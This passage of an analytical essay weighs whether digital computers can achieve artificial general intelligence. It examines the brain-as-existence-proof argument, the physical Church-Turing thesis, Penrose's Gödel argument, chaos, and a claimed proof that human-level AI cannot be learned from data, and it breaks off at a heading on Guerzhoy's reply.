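# Can digital computers reach artificial general intelligence, given how they differ from the human brain?

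## The argument that the brain proves AGI possible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work a human can. Companies and universities are trying to build one on digital computers, which compute by switching components between discrete states according to a program. Most of these efforts use neural networks, which are programs in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength. Whether this can work is disputed, and the human brain comes up early in most discussions of it. The existence-proof argument is that the brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so a physical object can have general intelligence, and people should therefore be able to build it into a computer.

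People who make this argument usually state it in a sentence or two. On 6 June 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told graduates at the University of Toronto that AI would one day do everything people can do. He reasoned that "the brain is a biological computer" and asked why a digital one should not do the same things (transcribed in Shimabukuro, 2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses the idea more cautiously. In a conversation recorded in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he calls the human brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. He treats the brain mainly as a yardstick, since he thinks nobody will know that a system is fully general until it matches everything the brain can do.

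Hassabis also describes the brain as a biological approximation to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any step-by-step procedure given unlimited time and memory. He says a brain could therefore, in theory, learn anything computable. That may be so, but the existence-proof argument depends on the reverse claim, that a computer can do whatever a brain does, which doesn't follow.

### Brains, chips and neural networks

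An adult brain weighs about 1,400 grams and uses about 415 kilocalories a day, according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. That works out to 20 watts, which matches the figure in Wang (2026), *How does the brain do more with less energy?* *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives 15 watts instead, and puts the number of neurons at roughly 80 billion.

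A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells. When the combined effect of these signals passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down its output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Other chemicals spread more widely and alter how whole groups of neurons respond. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of learning.

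A digital chip consists of transistors, tiny switches that an electrical signal turns on or off. Wired together, they do logic and arithmetic. Most computers follow the von Neumann design, in which a processor does the calculations and a separate memory holds the data and the program, so data must move back and forth between them. Brains have no such division. AIP Publishing quotes Abu Sebastian, part of an IBM team working on brain-inspired hardware, as saying that in the brain "synapses are both computing and storing information". Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at the same time, far more than an ordinary processor, but also have to fetch their data from memory.

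In a neural network each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that training also adjusts, and σ is a nonlinear function, without which many layers of units could do no more than one layer. Neurons inspired this design, but the units pass numbers to each other and involve no chemistry. Training begins with random weights. The computer runs an example through the network and measures the error, or loss, L. Backpropagation then calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the computer moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it: w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After an enormous number of these steps, the network may do its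 task well, although nobody has written rules for doing it.

The transformer is the type of network behind most large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. A transformer turns each piece into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention calculates how relevant the other pieces are to each piece and mixes their information into its list accordingly. During training, a transformer can process all the pieces of a passage at once, which suits GPUs.

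### From the brain to a chip

The brain shows that general intelligence exists in a physical system that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. General intelligence therefore doesn't inherently require a building full of machinery or a power station, though it might if built from other materials. One can still object that the brain doesn't produce intelligence by physical means alone. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of machine intelligence, Chalmers (2010) finds little evidence that a nonphysical process steers the brain, but he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

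The brains known to have general intelligence sit in bodies and grow up among other people, which also slightly complicates using the brain alone as the example. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) counts the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain among the fallacies of AI research, and notes that a growing number of researchers question it. If they are right, a computer would have to match more than the brain.

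To get from here to AGI on digital chips, the argument needs four further premises:

1. *Computability.* What the brain does is computable: a step-by-step procedure could work it out, with no limit on time, memory or energy.
2. *Feasibility.* Digital hardware can run such a procedure with the time, energy, materials and money that people could actually command.
3. *Discovery.* People can find the right program, by designing it or by training a network.
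4. *Timing.* They can do so soon.

Critics of the existence-proof argument say that the existence of a thing does not show that it could have come about in any other way, let alone that a computer running software could match it. Even a double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, cannot be simulated perfectly. These critics argue that brains and computers differ in so many respects that no conclusion about one applies to the other.

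Defenders reply that the same objection could be made to any simulation, and people do not normally assume that a simulation must fail until someone proves that it will work. A stronger objection would name the obstacle, for instance that intelligence depends on chaotic activity in neurons that is destroyed by rounding it to digital values. Critics answer that simulations usually serve to explain or predict a thing, and that nobody expects them to replace it. But this depends on what is being simulated, since a simulated pocket calculator gives correct sums even though a simulated storm produces no rain.

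The critics are right that the inference is not a proof, and "existence proof" is a misleading name for it if the conclusion is about chips. But a bare list of differences between brains and computers does not make the conclusion unlikely, as the defenders point out. The brain gives some reason to expect that a machine could be generally intelligent, and the strength of that reason depends on the four premises.

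Chalmers argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour), and that such an emulation would be an AI of at least human level. He expects this "before long", by which he means within centuries. He considers the physicist Roger Penrose's objection that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be a computational system, since engineers could build devices that exploit the same processes. That answer defends the possibility of AI, but if Penrose were right, the computability premise would still be false and AGI would need something other than a digital computer.

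The brain could show that AGI is possible in principle without showing that it is feasible on a digital computer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that planets orbit their stars without solving differential equations, and soap bubbles settle into a shape of least area without calculating one. If the brain likewise produces intelligent behaviour without computing it, then its existence doesn't show how hard intelligence is to compute. Built In's *Is the Human Brain a Computer?* (2023) sets out this argument but rejects it in the end. Marcus (2015), in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, disagrees with Dreyfus, arguing that parts of the brain transmit signals, integrate information and turn inputs into outputs, as computers do. But Marcus admits that nobody yet knows what kind of computer the brain is, or whether it is analog, digital or a mixture. So even if the brain is a computer,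 it remains unclear how much computing power a digital chip would need to do the same work. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* raises a practical objection to a target well beyond AGI, a system far more capable than people. It accepts that such a system is possible in principle, but argues that it is out of reach on present-day chips because of the energy it would use.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) dispute the discovery premise. They believe that AGI is impossible, but they are materialists, and they argue that nobody can obtain a model of the brain's dynamics, not that those dynamics would be uncomputable once known. A full physical description of a brain would have to include the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information. This is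 a serious obstacle to copying a brain particle by particle, but nobody is trying to build AGI that way. Their point about neural networks is closer to current practice. A mathematical theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes over a bounded range of inputs. As Landgrebe and Smith say, the theorem does not show that training on finite data will ever find the right weights.

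Supporters of the discovery premise often appeal to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. *Without a trajectory change, the development of AGI is likely* concludes that evolution's success puts a strict upper limit on how difficult the problem can be. This conclusion is too quick, for a reason that Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone asking how hard it is to evolve would be living on a planet where it did. Its evolution here therefore cannot by itself show whether the problem was easy or took extreme luck. Shulman and Bostrom think that the evolutionary record, after allowing for this effect, rules out many specific ways intelligence might be very hard to evolve, and that it should still raise confidence in human-level AI somewhat.

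They also estimate how much computing it would take to repeat evolution's search. Simulating a billion years of evolution of the world's nervous systems in one year would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ arithmetic operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. A more efficient search might cut the requirement by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, but they found no basis for choosing among these figures. An upper limit this high is of little practical use to engineers, so the discovery premise depends on people finding a shorter way.

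The argument from the brain gives almost no indication of when AGI will arrive. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* reports that Sutskever guessed three, five or maybe ten years. In May 2026 Hassabis said that AGI could come in four years or sooner, which Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes to his growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical path. In 2010 Chalmers, who also argued from the brain, thought software was the main bottleneck and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. These estimates differ because people hold different beliefs about AI research.

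### Copying a brain and matching what it does

Much of the disagreement over differences between brains and computers is about whether a machine has to copy the brain or only match its performance. The usual comparison is with flight, which aircraft achieve without flapping their wings. Shulman and Bostrom quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that birds, bats and insects had shown heavier-than-air flight to be possible before people mastered it.

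In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo says that anyone who objects that machines lack some property of the brain, such as learning from few examples, must also argue that AI needs the property and that engineers will not find it soon after their networks reach the brain's size and amount of training. His reason is that evolution makes things complicated and efficient whether or not a simple, wasteful design would also work, so the brain would look just as intricate even if AI were easy. His claim is about "transformative" AI, which need not match people at everything. His historical evidence is a graph showing that engines reached the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle at about the time the first aeroplanes flew.

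Kokotajlo himself calls this weak evidence, and it is only one case. Flight is also a single function that is easy to check, and aircraft match birds only in some respects. Airliners can't land on branches, for example. General intelligence by definition covers a wide range of work, so a property that computers lack could matter in more places. It still seems fair to apply the test to any claimed difference between brains and computers.

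Simulating a system can also take far more computation than matching what it does. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, compares two ways of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them, which is orders of magnitude slower. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz, is a real example. A perfectly faithful software copy struggled to run at full speed on a PC a thousand times faster, while rougher copies had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines. If the brain's methods of learning and reasoning can be written directly for silicon, the computation needed to simulate neurons is a poor guide to the computation needed for AGI. That is a big assumption, because nobody has a full account of those methods.

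Most AGI researchers are trying to match the brain's abilities rather than copy the brain itself. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, describes close emulation of the brain as "a quite small minority approach" in the field. Matching could be possible in principle even if copying is not. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explores the possibility that nobody can measure a brain's state well enough to duplicate a particular person's mind. He sees this as no barrier to a digital computer passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation.

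Whether a machine could be conscious is a separate question from whether it could be AGI. Some authors are interested in human-like AGI, which would reproduce the brain's way of working and, for some of them, its experience and understanding as well. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a machine could behave just as a person does and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he sets their objection aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Defining AGI by the work a system can do sets the objection aside in the same way. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, reports a median estimate of 90% for the probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. A person could accept or reject that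 estimate without changing their mind about AGI.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Mathematical and philosophical arguments bear mostly on computability, although proofs about what a machine can learn from data bear on discovery. Arguments that thought depends on living tissue bear on computability if the claim is that a chip could never do the tissue's job, and on feasibility if the claim is only that a chip would do it very badly. Estimates of the brain's computing power and energy use also bear on feasibility.

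Attempts to simulate whole brains test whether copying a brain is feasible, so their failures are weak evidence against a machine that works differently. Laboratory comparisons show where brains and neural networks differ, but a difference is evidence against feasibility or discovery only if the missing property is needed for the work and hard to supply in another way. The measured performance of AI systems is the most direct evidence on discovery. If a system on digital chips really has a human ability, someone has found a program for it, so the computability and feasibility premises also hold for that ability. Forecasts address timing, and they depend on what the forecaster already believes about the other three premises.

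## Can a digital computer compute what a brain does?

The computability premise is that some step-by-step procedure could work out what a brain does, given unlimited time and memory. This depends on a claim about physics that is often called the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis that the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed independently in the mid-1930s is a much weaker claim about what a person can calculate with pencil and paper. People often cite their thesis to defend the premise, but it is not strong enough to establish it.

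### The Church-Turing thesis and its physical version

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one at a time, according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it from the tape, much as a digital computer reads a program. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective if it has a finite number of exact instructions, it produces its result in a finite number of steps, and a person could in principle follow it with only pencil and paper, using no insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. Turing modelled his machine on the clerks who did such work for a living, who in 1936 were called "computers".

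The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a human clerk can calculate by following instructions, so it has no direct bearing on neurons. John Searle nevertheless wrote in 1992 that Church's thesis trivially implies that a digital computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this inference, because Church's and Turing's arguments concerned human calculation and do not support a claim about simulating physical systems. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, likewise argues that the thesis does not support the view that minds compute, which he regards as an empirical hypothesis. The mistake is easy to make. *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* describes its writer's astonishment at finding it in the printed version of an encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence that the writer had contributed.

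Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, state the physical version of the thesis as the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a form of it in 1985. If it is true, and the brain is a finite physical system, then the computability premise is also true. A procedure for simulating the brain would exist even if nobody ever learned enough about a brain to write it down.

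Nobody has proved the physical version. Copeland and Shagrir find "not a shred of evidence" that even a stronger form of it is false in the actual universe, but they think it is too early to call it true. Theorists have described several systems that would violate one form or another. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a familiar equation can start from a computable state and develop in a way no Turing machine can calculate, though nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible. István Németi and colleagues proposed a setup in which a computer stays on Earth while its user flies into a rotating black hole. Gravity slows the user's clock relative to the computer's, so the computer can run forever in what is a finite time for the user. The user could then learn whether any given program ever stops, which no Turing machine can work out in general.

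A 2015 result by Toby Cubitt and colleagues looks closer to ordinary matter. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every material in a certain family of models, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. The models are artificial, as Cubitt acknowledges, and a computer might still be able to simulate each material accurately. Similarly, a computer can run any program step by step, although no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. An AGI would have to produce intelligent behaviour, but not answer every question about where that behaviour eventually leads.

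None of these systems much resembles a brain, and physicists have found no exception elsewhere, so it would be surprising if brains were one. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, Aaronson discusses a case that once looked like an obstacle. When physicists simulate certain theories of particles on a grid, unwanted extra particles appear, however fine the grid. Physicists have since developed ways around the problem, but they haven't proved that any of these always works. Aaronson concludes that the failure of one simulation method doesn't make a piece of physics uncomputable. He also thinks that laws of physics that did make simulation uncomputable would look radically different from the ones physicists now believe.

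A Turing machine cannot predict the outcome of a truly random event, but one with a source of random numbers can produce outcomes with the same odds. That is enough for AGI, which doesn't have to predict what a particular person will do next.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose believes that the physical version is false, mainly for a mathematical reason. Suppose F is a formal system, a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer could check any proof in it. Kurt Gödel proved that if F is consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and can handle basic arithmetic, then there is a true sentence, G(F), that F cannot prove. F can prove that *if* F is consistent then G(F) is true, but it cannot prove that F is consistent.

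The philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded that no formal system F could match the human mind, because a person can see that G(F) is true even though F cannot prove it. But a person can see this only by knowing that F is consistent. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a system capturing all of someone's reasoning might be as complicated as a brain, and there is no reason to think that person could examine it and confirm that it is consistent.

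In his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose answered that people would recognise the axioms of such a system as true and its rules as valid, since they would be the axioms and rules of their own reasoning. This argument works only if the system's axioms and rules are listed in a form people can read. A neural network or a simulated brain takes in a statement and eventually gives an answer, but it has no explicit axioms. Mathematicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but Chalmers notes that these rules may be about as complex as the program.

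Penrose has a second argument that avoids this difficulty. It runs roughly as follows, with a mathematician speaking:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F contains every method of mathematical proof open to me.
2. My methods are sound: they prove only truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
3. A sound system is consistent, so G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
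5. But I have just established G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, and F′ is supposed to contain all such reasoning. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers takes this argument much more seriously, and finds its weak point in step 2, where the mathematician is certain of being sound. Adapting a result of the logician Martin Löb, he shows that such certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not the mathematician is a computer. The contradiction comes from a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G". If the mathematician believed G, G would be false. The mathematician is certain of having no false beliefs, and so concludes "I do not believe G". But this is G itself, so the mathematician now believes G. Chalmers therefore gives up the certainty and keeps the possibility that human reasoning is computable.

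Penrose (1996) replied that the contradiction comes from letting the mathematician have beliefs about any sentence. He restricted the argument to sentences of the form "this computation never stops". A reasoner who accepts every true sentence of this kind and no false ones can trust itself without contradiction, although Penrose acknowledged that such a reasoner could not be a computer.

Penrose's reply blocks Chalmers's general paradox, but it doesn't show that people are reasoners of this sort. The consistency of a formal system is itself a sentence of the permitted form, since it means that a search for a contradiction would never stop. So a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic still cannot prove its own consistency. The logic is compatible with Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians are not computers, but also with the conclusion that mathematicians cannot prove their own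 consistency either. Human mathematicians make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves, which seems to favour the second conclusion. Penrose says he means an idealised mathematician, but then he needs a reason to think that this idealised mathematician has an ability no actual brain has demonstrated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* reports the same objection to Lucas, that his argument fails if human minds are inconsistent or if nobody can establish that they are consistent.

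For Penrose to be right, the brain would also need to contain a physical process that computers cannot simulate. Ordinary quantum effects would not qualify, because a digital computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. He therefore looks to a future theory of quantum gravity and suggests that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Chalmers points out that anyone who rejects the argument from Gödel has little reason to accept that physics is uncomputable in this way.

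Some people take a more practical lesson from Penrose, described in Plus Magazine, that computers could never discover some things that are obvious to a human mathematician. For example, a chess computer can calculate many moves ahead but miss that a wall of pawns makes the game a draw. This view has become hard to defend now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so they evidently can find mathematical ideas that people had not found.

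Such proofs do not refute the formal argument. Penrose claims that for any given program, there is some truth that people could in principle establish and the program could not, even if it could prove many other theorems. The argument also has little bearing on useful work. Gödel's theorem limits systems that never contradict themselves, but a neural network that sometimes makes mistakes can assert its own Gödel sentence, just as a fallible person can. Few jobs, if any, seem to require anyone to prove their own consistency.

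### Chaos and the double pendulum

The brain also differs from a digital computer because it works with continuous quantities. For example, a neuron can fire at any moment, and the voltage across its membrane can take any value within a range (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026, *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*). A digital computer has to round such values. Deutsch pointed out that a Turing machine therefore cannot simulate a continuous system perfectly, which is why the physical version of the thesis is only that a computer can simulate a physical system to any desired accuracy. If the brain is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow rapidly, one might worry that no finite accuracy is enough.

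The double pendulum is a convenient test, because it is simple and chaotic. Suppose that a small error in its simulated position grows exponentially:

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the initial error as a fraction of the full swing, t is the time in seconds, and λ is the growth rate. The real rate depends on the pendulum and how hard it swings, but this example assumes 5 per second. An initial error of one part in a billion then reaches full size when e^(5t) = 10⁹, which gives t = ln(10⁹)/5, or about 4.1 seconds. After that, the simulation is no longer useful for predicting where the pendulum is. Each additional decimal digit of initial accuracy extends this time by ln(10)/5, or about 0.46 seconds. With the roughly 16 digits that computers normally use, the simulation would remain useful for about 7.4 seconds.

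Critics are right that nobody can predict a double pendulum for long, but the difficulty is in measuring its starting position, not in computability. Following the pendulum for a minute would take about 130 digits of precision, and a laptop can easily do arithmetic with that many. An atom is roughly a ten-billionth of a metre across, so knowing the position of a metre-long pendulum to within the width of an atom would allow a prediction of only about 4.6 seconds.

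The same limit applies to real double pendulums. Two that were identical to within an atom's width and released together would also be swinging differently after about five seconds. That difference would not mean that the second pendulum lacked some ability of the first. A simulation that departs from the original in this way has done no worse than a physical copy would, provided that it still moves as a double pendulum does.

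Noise makes it even less likely that intelligence depends on unlimited precision. The constant random motion of molecules in a neuron disturbs its voltage. Suppose, for illustration, that the voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and the random disturbance is about 0.1 millivolts. The rest of the brain could then distinguish at most about 1,000 levels, which a computer can represent with 10 binary digits. Chaos may amplify voltage differences smaller than the noise until they change what a person does, but those differences are partly random, and people remain intelligent despite them. A computer can add random disturbances of the same size if they turn out to matter.

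Small errors soon ruin a weather forecast for a particular day, but the same kind of model can still reproduce how hurricanes form, how large they grow and how fast they move. Klatzmann and Doerig explain that chaotic systems stay within a limited set of patterns, known as an attractor, and that a digital model can follow different paths through that set while keeping the long-run statistics. They make this point about consciousness, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to AGI, since intelligence depends on what a system can do over many occasions, not on repeating one exact sequence of spikes.

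The comparison with weather models has a limit, because a weather model keeps the right statistics only if its equations are roughly right. In a post about an IBM simulation that news reports had compared to a cat's brain, The New Atlantis suggested that small errors in simulated neurons might cancel out as noise or might add up to very different behaviour. If the errors are random, they are more likely to cancel out, since the brain tolerates its own noise. But if the simulated neurons omit something that real ones need in order to learn, every neuron will be wrong in the same direction and the errors will not cancel. This is a reason to doubt a particular model of the brain, and a better model could include what was missing.

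### Systems that nobody can model

Hubert Dreyfus's comparison of the brain to planets and soap bubbles is compatible with the physical version of the thesis, since a computer could still simulate the physics, however much computation that took. Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, reads Dreyfus as complaining mainly that AI researchers assumed intelligence was computable when they should have tested it. Whenever a method failed, they concluded that they needed a new one, never that the project was mistaken.

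Dreyfus did have some evidence. One of his targets was Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand. The more facts such a system holds, the longer it takes to find the relevant one, whereas people usually find it easier to recall things about a subject they know well. This was a good objection to Cyc, but it doesn't apply to neural networks, which store what they have learned in their weights and do not search through a list of facts. If the failures of the older programs counted against the computability of intelligence, the successes of neural networks should count in its favour, as Topper suggests.

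Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* makes a stronger claim. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) reconstructs their argument as saying that the human brain is a complex system, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, that emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour, and that no such model of a complex system is possible. Landgrebe and Smith say complex systems are hard to model because averages over time and space lose essential information and because behaviour depends on a long history as well as on the last step or two. They also say that any approximation will diverge exponentially from reality. This is the same problem as with the double pendulum, and the same replies apply.

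Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, objects that Landgrebe and Smith infer "there can be no method" from "we know of no method". They say they mean mathematical impossibility and cite as an example the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. But they give no comparable proof about brains. They accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but rely on the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that a sufficiently large advance is impossible. Rapaport also points out that a textbook on complex systems that they cite describes such systems as "algorithmic".

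His other objection seems to me the more damaging one for their case against AGI, though it is less mathematical.

Landgrebe and Smith require an AGI to predict the world exactly, which people don't do. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car needs only to be about as safe as they are, without a mathematical proof that it will never crash. People also sometimes miss a pun or give a routine answer to an urgent cry for help, two mistakes that Landgrebe and Smith say machines would make. Everyone acts on a partial picture of the world, and Rapaport argues that thinking would be impossible without one, because a mind that took in everything would be overwhelmed.

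He also rejects the assumption that an AGI must emulate the brain, which most AGI researchers are not trying to do. Human intelligence varies widely, and an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within that range.

At least one of the book's more specific claims now looks wrong in practice. Landgrebe and Smith held that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, though they make mistakes. This doesn't settle whether learning from data is intractable in a formal sense. Rapaport's reply shows that Landgrebe and Smith have not ruled out that a partial model of the world is good enough for AGI, though it doesn't establish that such a model is enough.

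### Uses that no list contains

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that general intelligence depends on noticing new affordances, which are opportunities or obstacles that the surroundings present to something with its own goals. A brick can hold a door open, crack a nut or weigh down a tarpaulin, and nobody could list all its uses in advance. They infer that an algorithm cannot handle uses that cannot be listed in advance, and that AGI is therefore out of reach for AI research that relies on algorithms.

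No finite list would contain every use of a brick, but a program doesn't need a list of its possible outputs. A short program can multiply numbers that nobody has multiplied before, and a language model can write sentences that aren't in its training data. A program that represented a brick's weight, hardness and shape could work out a use that its programmers had never considered. Defenders of the argument could answer that the programmers still chose which properties to represent. But evolution likewise fixed which kinds of light and sound human senses can detect, and people still find new uses for things.

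Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also have to explain how brains escape the limit, since a brain contains no complete list of uses either. If the physical version of the Church-Turing thesis is true, a sufficiently accurate simulation of a person in a workshop would find new uses for the tools there, as the person would. To rule this out, they have to show that the physics is uncomputable or give some other reason why a simulated organism would fail, and the open-endedness of the list does neither. They may be right that current AI systems lack goals of their own, but it would not follow that no program could have them.

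### Computable at what cost

None of the four arguments gives a strong reason to think the brain does something uncomputable. The computability premise is probably true, although it depends on a hypothesis about physics that nobody has proved. Even a proof would show only that a digital computer could do the brain's work in principle, because a Turing machine has as much tape and time as it needs.

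A further hypothesis, the extended Church-Turing thesis, does concern speed. In the computer scientist Andrew Yao's version, if some device can solve a problem in T steps, a Turing machine can solve it in at most Tᵏ steps, where k is a fixed number that depends on the problem. Quantum computers may be an exception. Even if the hypothesis is true, it allows for enormous differences in running time. Suppose that a brain did the equivalent of 10¹⁵ steps on some task and that k were 2. The Turing machine might then need 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 32,000 years at a billion billion steps per second. If k were 1, the same machine would finish in a thousandth of a second. We can't tell from theory alone which value of k is closer to the truth for the brain, or when anyone will have written the program.

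## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved mathematically, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that training on data will not produce a program with general intelligence in any realistic time. They accept the computability premise, because they regard human thought as a form of computation and so hold that a program that behaves like a person exists. But they dispute the discovery premise, arguing that nobody can find such a program by learning from examples of human behaviour. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" for a human mind.

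### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the time needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most about nᶜ steps for some fixed c. With n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Problems with a polynomial-time algorithm count as tractable and the rest as intractable.

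For many problems, a proposed answer is easy to check even if it is hard to find. In SAT, for example, the task is to decide whether any choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies every constraint in a list. Checking one choice is quick, but there are 2ⁿ choices. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. This is the P versus NP question.

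### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw as many pairs of a situation s and a behaviour b as needed from a distribution D. These samples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, even one that nobody has invented yet. Each situation is a string of n bits. The set B contains all possible behaviours, and its subset B_s contains those that people might show in situation s.

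The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that picks a human behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The search only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both δ and ε must be non-negligible, meaning that for large n they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 1,000 and d = 1, a program that succeeded 1.1% of the time would pass. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and the Ingenia theorem is that it is intractable.

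They derive the theorem from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the samples are n-bit strings that each carry a label, 0 or 1, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always gives the right label, or no program of at most k bits is right more than a minute fraction above half the time. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, since the two cases are so far apart, but Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is NP-hard. The rest of the proof is by contradiction:

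1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Give M the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with the strings as situations, the labels as behaviours and K set to k.
3. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
5. This procedure runs in polynomial time and is almost always right, so it solves an NP-hard problem. If no such procedure can exist, neither can M.

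The repetition in step 3 is feasible. If M succeeded only 1% of the time, there would be a chance of about 1 in 23,000 that 1,000 runs all failed, and about 40,000 test samples are enough to tell a program that scores 51% from one that scores 50%.

Hirahara's proof and this procedure both use random choices. The contradiction therefore requires assuming that even randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP in polynomial time (NP ⊄ BPP). This assumption is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP but is also widely believed.

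The theorem does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a version of SAT with at most three variables in each constraint, takes exponential time. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than polynomial. For example, one that took 2^√n steps would need about 10³⁰ of them at n = 10,000. Hirahara's result is about NP-hardness, so the refutation does not affect it. The hardness results in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, which appeared in July 2026, assumed the hypothesis and can no longer rely on it. The refutation does make it harder to say how fast the required resources grow in the intractable cases. Van Rooij and colleagues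 write of "astronomical" resources, but NP-hardness alone never implied exponential growth, and the hypothesis was the usual reason for expecting it.

### Guerzhoy's reply

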